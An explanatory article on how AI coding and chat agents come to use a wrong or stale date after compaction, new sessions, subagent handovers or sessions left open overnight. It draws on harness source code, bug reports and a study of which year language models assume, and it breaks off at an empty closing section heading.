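# Why AI agents lose track of the date after a context reset, and how date checks correct them

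## How an agent learns the date, and what a context reset is

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as reading and editing files, running commands and sending messages. Agents now work on single jobs for hours or days, and some of them get the date wrong when they resume a job. For example, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, kept an inbox of folders named by date and had the agent work through one folder a day. On 23 June 2026, the user asked in Japanese for today's batch, but the agent went back to the 22 June folder and kept working there until the user corrected it.

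The user's bug report, *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026), names two likely causes. Cursor had written a line into the session giving the date as Monday 22 June, and a summary of earlier work pointed to that day's folder. A reply in the thread explains that the date Cursor gives the agent at the start of a chat stays there for the rest of the conversation. The user described a new session, while the reply described a single chat that ran past midnight, and the thread doesn't establish which it was. The user wanted "today" to mean the date in Cursor's line, but that line was a day old, so the agent would still have used the same folder.

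### A model works from text alone

A language model has no clock. It takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code therefore resends the whole context with each request: the standing instructions, the project's notes, every earlier message and tool result, and the new message at the end. The date can reach the model only as words in that text. The developer Tom McFarlin, who leaves Claude Code sessions open for weeks, noticed that, as a result, a twelve-hour absence looks the same in the conversation as a one-minute absence.

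Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Its parts include the tools, the guardrails, context management and the loop that calls the model, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). The context window is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. It has a fixed size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and must also hold the model's output.

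Ordinary code in the harness determines what goes into the window and in what order. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the contents for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A system message, the tool definitions and a set of instructions for the model come first. Standing instructions that the harness places at the start of the context are called a system prompt. Next come the rules on what the agent may touch, any instructions from the user's configuration, a short description of the local environment, and then the user's message. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the text keeps growing.

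Notes on disk enter the same way. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md, where people record project conventions, and one named MEMORY.md, where the model keeps notes from earlier sessions. In the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, nearly 8,000 tokens load before the user types anything, and the user's first request adds 45 more.

This text contains today's date only if a programmer put it there. Bolin's January 2026 sample of the Codex environment description gives the working directory and the command shell but no date. About a month later, the code change *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* (2026) added the local date and time zone to that description.

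### The routes by which a date arrives

The most direct way for an agent to learn the date is from a line in the system prompt. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) specifies a system message with a "Knowledge cutoff" line followed by a "Current date" line. The knowledge cutoff, or training cutoff, is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's example pairs a cutoff of June 2024 with a current date of 28 June 2025, so the model has to allow for a year of events missing from its training data. In OpenAI's software library, the command that sets the current date takes the conversation's start date, so the line is out of date by the next day unless the harness rewrites it.

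Chat products use this route too. As of March 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what the Claude apps supply at the start of every conversation. By late November, the example was Anthropic's current models and products instead. Both versions add that updates to these prompts do not apply to the Claude API. Developers who use the API to build their own software on the model have to supply the date themselves.

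Codex and Cursor put the date in a block of facts about the session, which works much like a line in the system prompt and can go wrong in the same ways. The date can become stale, or the harness can supply the wrong date, and a model that relies on its context will then use it. *Incorrect year in agent context (user_info shows 2025 instead of 2026)* (2026), a Cursor thread, describes a date line that was wrong by a full year. A reply calls this a known issue that an earlier fix had not fully resolved, and suggests that users state the year in their prompts.

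An agent can also get the date from a stamp on each message. OpenClaw is an agent that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Date and time* describes how the harness wraps every incoming message in a header with the weekday, date, time to the second and time zone. A setting adds the time elapsed. Because a new stamp comes only with a new message, an agent that works alone through the night doesn't get one.

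The model can instead call a tool that returns the time. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's clock tool, and any agent with access to a command line can run the system's date command. In the thread *Agent doesn't know what day it is*, Cursor's staff confirmed that Cursor was not passing the date to the agent and endorsed running the date command as a workaround. A tool result is current at the moment of the call, but the model has to make the call. OpenClaw's developers ran into this problem after keeping the date out of the system prompt so that its text would stay the same from call to call, which lets the model's provider reuse earlier processing (prompt caching). Agents then made wrong claims about the day of the week. To correct this, *fix(system-prompt): hint session_status for date/time instead of embedding it* added a single line telling the model which tool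 shows the current time.

Dated files are a less obvious way for an agent to learn the date. Log entries, folder names, the agent's own notes and summaries of earlier work are full of dates, each correct when it was written. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how machines answer questions about time, gives the example of a document from 4 August 2015, in which a system has to read the word "today" as that day. An agent has to read its notes the same way. If MEMORY.md contains the sentence "the release goes out tomorrow", it is useless or misleading unless the agent knows when it was written. In the Cursor case, the agent treated the previous day's folder name and summary as evidence of the current date.

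When no route supplies a date, the model guesses one from its training data, and the guessed year tends to be early. *Cursor Slack Background Agent thinks its 2024* (2025) is a user's report of this problem, filed in June 2025 after an agent had to make a change that depended on the year.

An agent can get dates from several of these routes at once. A long session may contain a date line from Monday, message timestamps from Tuesday and a log from last month, often with no label showing which date is current.

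### What a context reset is

A context reset, in the broad sense, is any event that removes earlier context. In an article on harnesses for long-running work, Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, only for emptying the context window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff, and contrasts this with compaction. The broad sense fits the date problem better because any of the events below can remove the date.

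Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary to free room in the context window. Claude Code does this automatically as the window approaches its limit, and it can also compact a long conversation that the user has left idle. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps the user's requests, key technical concepts, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. It leaves out full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The date is not listed separately, though it may be included in one of the other items. According to *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a mistaken conclusion can also remain after the material that would have exposed it is gone.

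Clearing deletes or shortens old parts of the context without summarizing them. It usually targets old tool outputs. Cloudflare's agent software truncates these by default in all but the four most recent messages, according to its *Conversation state and memory*. The result of a date command run an hour ago is one such output, although a short one may be left intact. Clearing can also go wrong. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic began removing the model's older reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

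A new session starts with an empty conversation. The model gets only the system prompt and any notes the harness loads from disk. Users often start new sessions themselves, but a harness may also start one automatically. In *Your AI Agent Forgets Everything at 4 AM*, Wu Long traced an agent's missing memories of the previous evening to an OpenClaw default that opens a new session for the first message after 4 a.m. local time.

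In a handover, the main agent gives part of the job to a subagent, which has its own context window. In Claude Code, the subagent reads a task description written by the main agent, a shorter system prompt and, in most cases, the project's CLAUDE.md, but not the conversation so far. If the user mentioned the date in that conversation and the main agent left it out of the task description, the subagent has to find it another way.

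Leaving a session open overnight is not a context reset, because it removes nothing from the context. It still belongs with resets because the date in the context becomes outdated, which leaves the agent just as wrong about the current date.

### Temporal hallucination and its neighbours

"Hallucination" usually means a confident output from a language model that has no basis in fact. A temporal hallucination is a confident statement or action based on a wrong date, or on a mistake about what is past or future. The Cursor agent's work on the folder for 22 June counts as one, even though the model's conclusion was reasonable given the text it had. The term applies whether the model or the harness is at fault. In agents, the error is often an action and can be hard to spot. In this case, the agent processed a real folder and nothing crashed.

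Having outdated facts is a different fault from lacking the current date. The programmer Simon Willison compared Anthropic's published system prompts and found that the one for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. He writes that without that sentence the model would deny Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and what it had learned about the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. Having the exact date in its context would not have helped the older model much, because the date does not show who won an election held after the model's cutoff.

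Faulty calendar arithmetic is another distinct problem. Piryani and colleagues use the question of how old Barack Obama was when he won the Nobel Peace Prize. Answering it requires subtracting his birth year, 1961, from the year of the prize, 2009, to get 48. A model can recall both years and still subtract incorrectly, and the calculation doesn't use today's date.

Different faults can produce the same error. An agent that calls a Wednesday a Tuesday may have yesterday's date, or it may have the right date but have miscalculated the weekday. OpenClaw's developers attributed their agents' weekday errors to the missing date. A timestamp that includes the weekday, like the one in OpenClaw's message headers, addresses both possibilities. Otherwise, a wrong date calls for a trusted clock, an outdated fact for a search or a newer model, and an arithmetic error for a few lines of code.

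"Date verification gate" is a descriptive label, not a standard term, for checks that hold back an agent's action or reply until the date it relies on has been confirmed against a trusted clock. Many practitioners instead write a standing instruction to look up the time before answering or scheduling anything. This is weaker because the model can skip the lookup even when it has a clock. Vaughan calls such instructions "aspirational at best" when the harness gives the model no clock to consult.

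## The year a model assumes when nobody tells it

A model with no date in its context still has to choose between writing "the 2026 World Cup was" and "the 2026 World Cup will be", and it falls back on its training to do so. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured which year models assume in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), using one test of verb tense and one of direct questions. In models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, both tests gave a year within about one year of the end of the training data. The two tests gave different results when the researchers tried to change the year.

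### Two measures of the current year

The tense test gives a model a phrase such as "In 1960 there", without mentioning today's date, and records how probable the model makes each possible next word. "Was" and "were" are much more probable when the phrase names 1960, while "will" is more probable when it names a year far in the future. The associative current year is the first year in the tested range for which "was" and "were" together become less probable than "is", "are" and "will" together. The test groups present and future forms because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". It can leave out other words because these five took up, on average, more than 90% of the probability in every model.

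In the second test, the researchers used ten prompts to get the model to state the current year. They took its most probable answer to each prompt, then averaged the years and rounded to a whole number to get the model's "declarative current year." Some prompts are direct, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Others require the year as part of another task, such as working out which weekday Valentine's Day falls on this year or writing a yearly summary with the current year at the top. An agent does something similar when it dates a log entry.

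Training has two main phases, and the researchers tested models from both. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave base models sentences to finish, such as "Today, the year is". In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on example requests paired with good answers, so the researchers gave fine-tuned models ordinary questions and instructions.

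### Verb tense follows the training data

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the tense test on 13 base models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and training cutoffs from September 2020 to December 2023. On average, the associative current year was off from the cutoff by 0.85 years. An older method, based on finding the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

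Eight of the 13 models switched tense one or two years too early, four in the right year, and one a year late. Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, for example, has a cutoff of December 2023 but switched at 2022. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. With the month added, OLMo2-7B switched at January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

The result doesn't depend on the exact words. The change from past to present also showed up when the researchers tried six other openings and twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

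Knowledge of events was a much worse guide. The researchers asked for the latest holder of 18 titles and offices, including the host of the most recent Winter Olympics and the current British prime minister. An answer of PyeongChang for the Olympics, for example, implies a date between 2018 and 2021. Base versions of OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, named the correct holder as of their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. They named an earlier holder for 81% and no valid holder for the rest. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the time. A model that inferred the date from the latest events it could recall would therefore tend to arrive at one well before its cutoff.

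OLMo2's developers publish its training data, so researchers could use it to study where the assumed year comes from. Pre-training ran in two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. The researchers counted how often each verb followed the phrase "In [year] there" in samples of both. The tense test gives 2020 when applied to the counts from the first stage and 2024 for those from the second. The models' choice of tense closely tracks the text they learned from. The 1-billion-parameter model's assumed year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, and the 7-billion-parameter model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

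The same data suggests why models tend to assume a year that is too early. In the first-stage text, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008, even though the training data ran to 2023. In the second stage it was 2010. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so at the cutoff, little has been written yet about the last few months. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits both the early switches in tense and the outdated answers about events.

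The tendency to assume too early a date can show up in a product. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case that Willison posted in September 2025. When asked for the key events of December 2024, Google's image model Nano Banana replied that the date was in the future. Its documented cutoff was June 2025, so the date it assumed was at least six months before the end of its training data.

### Fine-tuning settles the stated year

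Base models give inconsistent answers when asked what year it is. After pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and the model assigned only about 6% probability to the year it gave. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The 7-billion-parameter version went from an average of 2016 to answering 2023 every time. Later training changed little.

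Fine-tuning could have this effect because the model learns to answer questions, or because the example answers contain recent years. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered data. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The model trained on this version consistently answered 2021. A control model, fine-tuned on the full data, answered 2023 and assigned its answers more than twice the probability that the other model did. Learning to answer questions was enough to make the model's answers consistent, but it needed the years in the examples to reach 2023.

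In eight further versions, the researchers kept all the examples but shifted the four-digit numbers by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years ahead. The year the model gave shifted by the same amount in seven of the eight versions and was off by one year in the other. The model with a shift of −35 gave 1988, and the one with +200 gave 2223.

A developer who fine-tunes an older base model on newer examples may therefore get a model that states a later year than its verb tenses imply. However, the evidence on how a model comes to state a particular year is from two sizes of one model family. The researchers also worked hard to select prompts that both base and fine-tuned models would answer with a year. In everyday use, a model may decline to name a year or reply that it can't know.

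### Separate pathways inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues examined the internals of OLMo2-7B and found that the model does not use a single stored current date for both tests, even though fine-tuned OLMo2 gives about the same year on each.

To test verb tense, they ran the model on a sentence with one year, such as 1960, and replaced a small part of its internal state with the matching part from a run on another year, such as 2040. If that part carries the information that decides the tense, the next word should change from "was" to "will". They found a single direction in the model's internal state that worked this way, from layer 4 to layer 22, at the position of the year's last digits. Swapping a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which matches the share of cases where the tense was supposed to stay the same.

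The researchers compare this mechanism to the way models recall facts. Just as a model that has read many sentences about Paris links the name to France, it seems to link "1960" to the past and "2040" to the future. If this comparison is right, the model chooses a tense using a label it has learned separately for each year, rather than by comparing the year in the sentence with a stored "now". A developer would then have no single date to update inside the model.

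To study the stated year, the researchers switched off parts of the network, five layers at a time at one word position, and measured how much the answer changed. They compared "What is the current year?" with "Current year:", and did the same for questions about today's date. Which layers and words mattered depended on the phrasing. The first token of the prompt often had the greatest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. They found no pathway shared by all the phrasings, and none that matched the pathway for tense.

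### Attempts to change the year

The easiest way to change the year a model assumes is to state it. The researchers put the line "The current year is", followed by a target year, into the system prompt and repeated the tests for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A normally fine-tuned OLMo2-1B stated the target year exactly in 50.7% of cases, with an average error of 6.82 years. A second version, fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt throughout, stated the target year in 94.6% of cases (94.0% in a separate comparison in the same paper), with an average error of 0.45 years. This version had learned to read the year from the line even though the year was always the same during fine-tuning.

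The line in the system prompt hardly changed the models' verb tenses. The associative current year, at which a model switches tense, matched the target in 1.4% of cases for the first model and 1.7% for the second, and it always fell between 2019 and 2030. When told that the year was 2058, both models stated 2058 but switched tense at 2030. The line failed to set the tense even for about half of the plausible years, as well as for remote ones such as 1900 or 2250. A match rate of 1.7% across 351 target years is about six matches, all of which must fall among the 12 years from 2019 to 2030.

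The researchers repeated this test on larger and newer models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, without training them further. The table shows the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense matched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
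| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Three Qwen models stated the supplied year every time, but none of the nine models scored close to that on tense. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B stated the supplied year far less often than the 12B version, and the paper doesn't give a reason. The scores also don't show whether a model failed to pick up the year or treated it as implausible, and most of the target years are implausible ones for a language model to be running in. A harness normally supplies a year shortly after the cutoff, so the low scores in the middle column may understate how well an ordinary date line works.

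Fine-tuning on shifted years had moved the stated year precisely, but it moved the year at which the models switched tense only over a short distance. With targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, the models switched tense at 2029, 2040 and 2050. For the five other targets, four from 1988 to 2017 and one at 2223, the switch returned to between 2020 and 2022. The paper concludes that no method moves both measures at once, but for 2029 and 2041, shifted fine-tuning brought both to within a year of the target.

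Those two successes are weaker than they look. The researchers also scored each model's tense over every year from 1900 to 2250. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct tense, which is past for years before the target year and present or future from then on. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that gave both tenses equal odds for every year would score about 0.69. The model with a target of 2041 scored 1.24, so it must have put high probability on the wrong tense for many years, even though it first switched tense close to its target year.

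Weight editing changes selected parameters directly, without a full round of training. One edit rewrote only the fact of the current year. It set the stated year correctly for all eight targets, but the tense switch stayed between 2020 and 2023. Another edit rewrote the links between years and tenses. It moved the switch to within six years of every target, with scores of 0.10 or less on the measure just described, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

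The stated year probably matters more to a harness developer, because an agent uses it to name files, write search queries and work out deadlines. The study gives good reason to expect that a date line can set the year, at least in models whose training included such lines. It is still unclear whether the leftover tense habits affect an agent's decisions. An agent could state the right year and still describe a recent software release as upcoming, but van Adrichem and colleagues measured only which verb came next.

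### The gap between cutoff and use

Assuming a year close to the training cutoff can cause problems because a model is already months out of date when it is released, and people keep using it for a long time afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its launch date on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, as 8 September 2026 and its end of life as no sooner than 8 September 2027. The model was therefore 131 days past its cutoff when it launched on Bedrock, and will be more than 16 months past it by the earliest date it could be retired.

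If the model gets no date and assumes the year of its cutoff, 2026, it is right from 8 September to 31 December 2026, which is less than four months. It is then wrong for the remaining eight months or more. Most of the base models in the Stanford study leaned early, and if this model does the same and assumes 2025, it is wrong from the first day. If people use the model evenly over the twelve months from 8 September 2026, the midpoint of its use falls in March 2027, about ten months after the cutoff. The best single guess would therefore be 2027, a year that the training data can mention only as the future. These cases are only illustrations, because OpenAI does not publish which year GPT-6 Astra assumes without a date.

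Other labs' models have similar gaps. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, apparently the knowledge cutoff, for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives September as the release month for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and October for Haiku 5.5, so these models were about three or four months behind at release. Because they came out late in the year, even a model that assumes it is still the year of its cutoff will soon be wrong about the year.

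A model's knowledge cutoff can also vary by domain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but states that the model's knowledge of some domains may end in January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that document to 2 September 2026. By then, the model was five months behind in its best-covered domains and may have been more than a year and a half behind in others.

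Anthropic has dealt with this by publishing two dates. The training data cutoff is the end of the range of data used in training. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were July 2025 and January 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *models overview* listed both dates for three models, and they were zero to five months apart. If thin coverage of the final months makes models tend to assume an earlier year, the reliable knowledge cutoff should predict that year better than the training data cutoff does. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared their results only with the training data cutoff, so nobody has tested this.

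Laboratories sometimes use the system prompt to inform a model of events after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains that model's system prompt of 9 November, which states that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt adds that these events came after the model's training cutoff and that this notice is the model's only source of information about them. It also instructs the model to check for newer information when it can search. Such a notice covers a few events that users are likely to ask about, but the model still lacks information about everything else that happened after its cutoff.

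According to the same prompt, users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages may correctly report a different knowledge cutoff from the current model's. If no date is present, the assumed year could therefore change when a model with different training data takes over.

### From a missing date to a lost date

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models on short, isolated prompts. The models were not working as agents, had no tools and had not gone through a context reset, so applying the results to an agent that has lost track of the date is an inference.

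Once the date is gone from its context, a model should assume the same year as a model that was never given the date. The main argument for this is that models have no memory between calls. A user's report of a Cursor agent that took the year to be 2024 in June 2025 fits this explanation, but it is a single report and doesn't identify the cause.

There are also reasons to expect agents to behave differently. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the models behind the leading commercial agents are more capable. A model that reasons before it answers could get a better estimate than its cutoff year by adding the usual delay before release and some months of use to its cutoff. It could also detect that the date is missing from its context and call a clock tool. The study didn't cover either possibility.

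After a reset, an agent's context usually includes some dated files or notes, which the study's prompts lacked. A log from last week could help the model infer the correct year, but an old design document could make it assume an earlier one. The study's results should therefore apply best to a new session or a subagent that starts with no dated material.

They also concern only the year. Training data can explain why an agent assumes it is 2025 when it is 2026, but not why the Cursor agent was still working on the 22 June folder a day later.

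## What happens to the date when a session is compressed, restarted or left overnight

An agent can start a session with the right date and lose it later, because the harness treats parts of the context differently. In a reset, it may keep the system prompt word for word, summarize the conversation, discard tool results and reload notes from disk. What happens to the date depends on which of these contained it. The model may have no date left and guess, or it may have an old date and treat it as current. A word such as "tomorrow" may also remain without the date when it was written.

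### How Codex compacts a session

Codex's source code is public, so people outside OpenAI can follow its compaction step by step. *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) describes those steps for the code as of early March 2026.

Codex compacts a conversation when it reaches a certain length, regardless of how much time has passed. By default, this happens once the conversation fills 90% of the context window, which is 180,000 tokens in a window of 200,000. Users can lower this limit but not raise it. The date can therefore change several times before a quiet session is compacted, while a busy session may be compacted several times in an afternoon.

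Codex checks a session's length during a turn, when the model has more tool calls to make, and also before each turn. So if a session crosses the limit at the end of an evening's work, Codex compacts it the next morning, after the user sends a message and before the model reads it.

If the model comes from a provider other than OpenAI, Codex then adds a message to the end of the conversation requesting a handoff summary that another model can work from. The message lists what the summary should cover: progress and key decisions, important context and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue. The list doesn't include the current date or the dates on which things happened, though a model may add them anyway, especially if the task depends on them. Users can replace the request with their own wording.

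With OpenAI's own models, Codex instead sends the conversation to an OpenAI server, which returns a shorter version. The core of this version is an encrypted item that OpenAI's guide to compaction describes as opaque and not intended for people to read, so a user can't check whether a date was kept. According to the explainer *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, a user's own summary instructions have no effect when the server shortens the conversation.

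Codex then throws out the old conversation. For a non-OpenAI model, the new history consists of up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages, followed by the summary. Codex leaves out the summaries from earlier compactions, so a date in the first summary lasts only if the model copies it into each later summary.

According to OpenAI documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, OpenAI's server also keeps all earlier user messages verbatim. It folds the model's replies, its tool calls and their results into the encrypted item. A request to "send it tomorrow" therefore survives word for word, but the clock reading that showed which day it was may be lost.

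Finally, Codex reinserts the session facts (the working directory, permissions, model and date). It inserts a full set at the next turn if the compaction ran between turns, or places them just before the user's last message if it ran mid-turn. The discussion of a code change by charley-oai (2026), in *core*, gives the recommended order as the system prompt, the earlier user messages, the session facts, the last user message and the summary.

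This last step, which is fairly recent, keeps an old date from remaining in the history after a compaction. Before charley-oai merged the change on 6 February 2026, Codex reused the history from OpenAI's server unchanged, so old instructions about permissions and working mode could carry over. The change made Codex delete those instructions and insert current ones. About three weeks later, *feat* added the date to the session facts.

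Compaction can even remove outdated dates from a Codex session. Bolin explains that when something changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message where possible instead of editing the earlier one, which preserves the cached text. *feat* applies this approach to the date. A session that began on Monday can therefore contain three date lines by Wednesday, and only the last is right. Compaction drops the harness's old date lines, and the rebuilt context has only one.

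Codex can still restore an outdated date, because it records the date when a turn begins and reuses that record when it rebuilds the context. If a turn starts at 22:00 on Monday and Codex compacts the context during that turn, at 02:00 on Tuesday, the restored session facts would probably still give Monday's date. A subagent that Codex starts to review code copies its date from the main agent's turn, so it would have the same wrong date. Both points follow from the code of February and March 2026, not from reported failures. Codex has since gained time reminders, which Vaughan describes.

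### Where each date ends up

Other harnesses work differently. Claude Code is the most useful comparison because Anthropic documents how compaction affects each part of the context.

A date in the system prompt survives compaction but goes out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's compaction leaves the system prompt unchanged because the prompt isn't part of the message history. If a harness writes "Monday 5 October" there when a session starts and never updates it, perhaps to preserve prompt caching, the prompt will still show that date on Thursday.

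Vaughan warns that a date typed into a prompt doesn't survive compaction, but that depends on the harness. Codex keeps recent user messages, so "It's Monday, start on the invoices" can remain in the context on Thursday, even after a compaction. Keeping the outdated day may do more harm than losing it, because the agent has no reason to check the date again. Claude Code summarizes the user's messages along with the rest of the conversation, and the summary could keep the invoice request but drop the day.

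When a session is compressed, a clock reading from a tool is usually lost. Codex discards tool results or folds them into the encrypted item, and Claude Code's summary leaves out full tool outputs. The reading can remain if the model repeated it in a reply and the summary included it, but it is then an old date without a label, like a stale line in the system prompt.

Notes reloaded from disk keep their old dates. Claude Code reloads MEMORY.md and the project's main CLAUDE.md after every compaction. According to a newer version of Anthropic's page, it also re-reads up to five of the most recently changed files that the agent read or edited during the session. If the agent keeps a daily log, yesterday's log is probably one of them the next morning. A file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path, but if the log is named by date, the path still contains yesterday's date. Compaction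 can therefore make old dates more prominent, because a shorter log returns in full while the conversation around it shrinks to a summary.

A reset can also remove the instruction to check the date. In Claude Code, a rule in a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md disappears at compaction and returns only when the agent next reads a file in that subdirectory. The list of available skills, which are packaged instructions that the model loads when it needs them, doesn't return, though skills the agent has already used do. A rule to run the date command before every log entry is therefore better placed in the main CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reloads after compaction.

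### Restarted and idle sessions

A new session usually fixes a stale date because the harness writes the opening context from scratch. When a saved session resumes, the harness instead replays the stored history, including any dates in it, and has to detect that time has passed.

In Codex, *feat* stored the date with each turn so that it would survive a resume, and made the harness send an update when the date had changed. However, *World State Persistence* (2026) explains that, until a set of changes on 25 June 2026, Codex restored such facts by piecing them together from the records of individual turns, which could suppress or duplicate changes to the environment. If Codex suppressed a change of date, the resumed agent would keep working from the old one. This effect is possible but not recorded in the article, which lists complaints about task drift, duplicate file updates and lost environment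 context.

Many sessions never restart. Willison had 11 idle Claude Code sessions open when he wrote the blog post *24th April 2026*. He often returns to a session after a day or longer, and estimates that he spends more time prompting in these sessions than in ones he started recently. He is one unusually heavy user, but returning to old sessions this often makes a stale date an everyday risk.

Leaving a session alone can also lead to a true reset. Claude Code can automatically compact an idle conversation, and Mux, another tool for coding agents, offers this as an option. Someone who stops work on Monday evening can come back on Tuesday to an agent that has only a summary of Monday's work.

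Users and developers may not notice that an idle session has lost something. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug, unrelated to dates, that kept deleting the model's older reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working in those sessions, with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

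### No date remains

The clearest recorded case of a date lost in a reset comes from OpenClaw, whose agents keep daily notes in files named by date. The standing instructions in AGENTS.md can include a step to read the day's notes, memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md, at the start of a session. The agent has to replace the placeholder with the actual date.

After a compaction, OpenClaw inserts the key sections of AGENTS.md again and tells the agent to repeat its startup reading and treat the summary as a hint. Until March 2026, however, it didn't replace the date placeholder in those sections with an actual date. The agent had just lost most of its conversation and had to work out which notes to open. According to comments in the code by chengzhichao-xydt and jalehman, agents guessed the date from their training cutoff. An agent that guesses a date a year too early will probably look for a file that doesn't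 exist, and so resume without the notes meant to replace its lost context.

New sessions had the same problem. When a user typed only /new or /reset, OpenClaw replaced the message with a fixed startup prompt that contained no date. OpenClaw normally adds the time to incoming messages, but one of the code paths for these commands skipped that step. On that path, the agent had instructions to read its daily notes but could not tell which day they were from without calling a tool.

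After a compaction, the fix, numbered 32381, replaces the placeholder with the date in the user's time zone and adds a line with the current time. One test sets the clock to 14:00 UTC on 3 March 2026 and checks that the resulting text names memory/2026-03-03.md. The harness writes today's date into every placeholder, so an agent that also needs yesterday's notes still has to work out that file name, but it can now count back from the correct date. For /new and /reset, the fix only adds the current time to the startup prompt, and the agent works out the file name from that.

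These were true resets, and the developers' explanation fits the Stanford finding that models without a date default to a year near their training cutoff. But the developers gave that explanation in a code comment and didn't publish a count of wrong guesses. Their tests check the text that the harness produces, not what an agent does with it.

### An old date remains

In the recorded cases from Cursor, by contrast, the agents had a date, but it was old. In *Agent doesn't know what day it is*, a user describes opening a chat on a Saturday and returning on Monday to ask about a stock price. The agent replies that the market is closed because it is Saturday. The user says this often happens with the first prompt of the day, especially after a weekend. The report mentions no compaction or restart, so it describes a long session rather than a context reset.

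Cursor's staff replied that Cursor doesn't pass the date to the agent, which is hard to reconcile with the symptom. Without a date, the model couldn't know that the chat began on a Saturday unless the user mentioned it or the agent checked a clock that day. The user suspected that the date came from the opening of the chat, and another person in the thread agreed. Cursor was also supplying dates at about that time. In *Today is the Wrong Year*, a user of a version from February 2026 traced a wrong year to the context that Cursor adds. A date line left over from Saturday is the most likely explanation for the stock market answer, though Cursor could have changed its behavior between the two versions.

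The reply in *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date*, from June, confirms that Cursor kept a chat's opening date past midnight. In that case, the date line and the summary both pointed to 22 June, so nothing in the context suggested that either was out of date, and comparing them would have made an agent more confident in the wrong folder.

It is less clear whether this case involved a true reset. The stale date line fits the reply's account of one long chat better than the user's account of a new session, because a session started on 23 June should have opened with that date. On either account, a summary had replaced some of the earlier conversation, but the old date line alone was enough to cause the error.

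Claude Code has had a similar fault. Its release notes, reproduced in *Compare Versions*, include a fix for background sessions that didn't give the model the correct date when a user reconnected after the computer had been asleep. The entry describes no loss of context, so this is also a problem of long sessions. A harness can therefore have code for updating the date and still miss a change of day.

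### "Tomorrow" remains without its day

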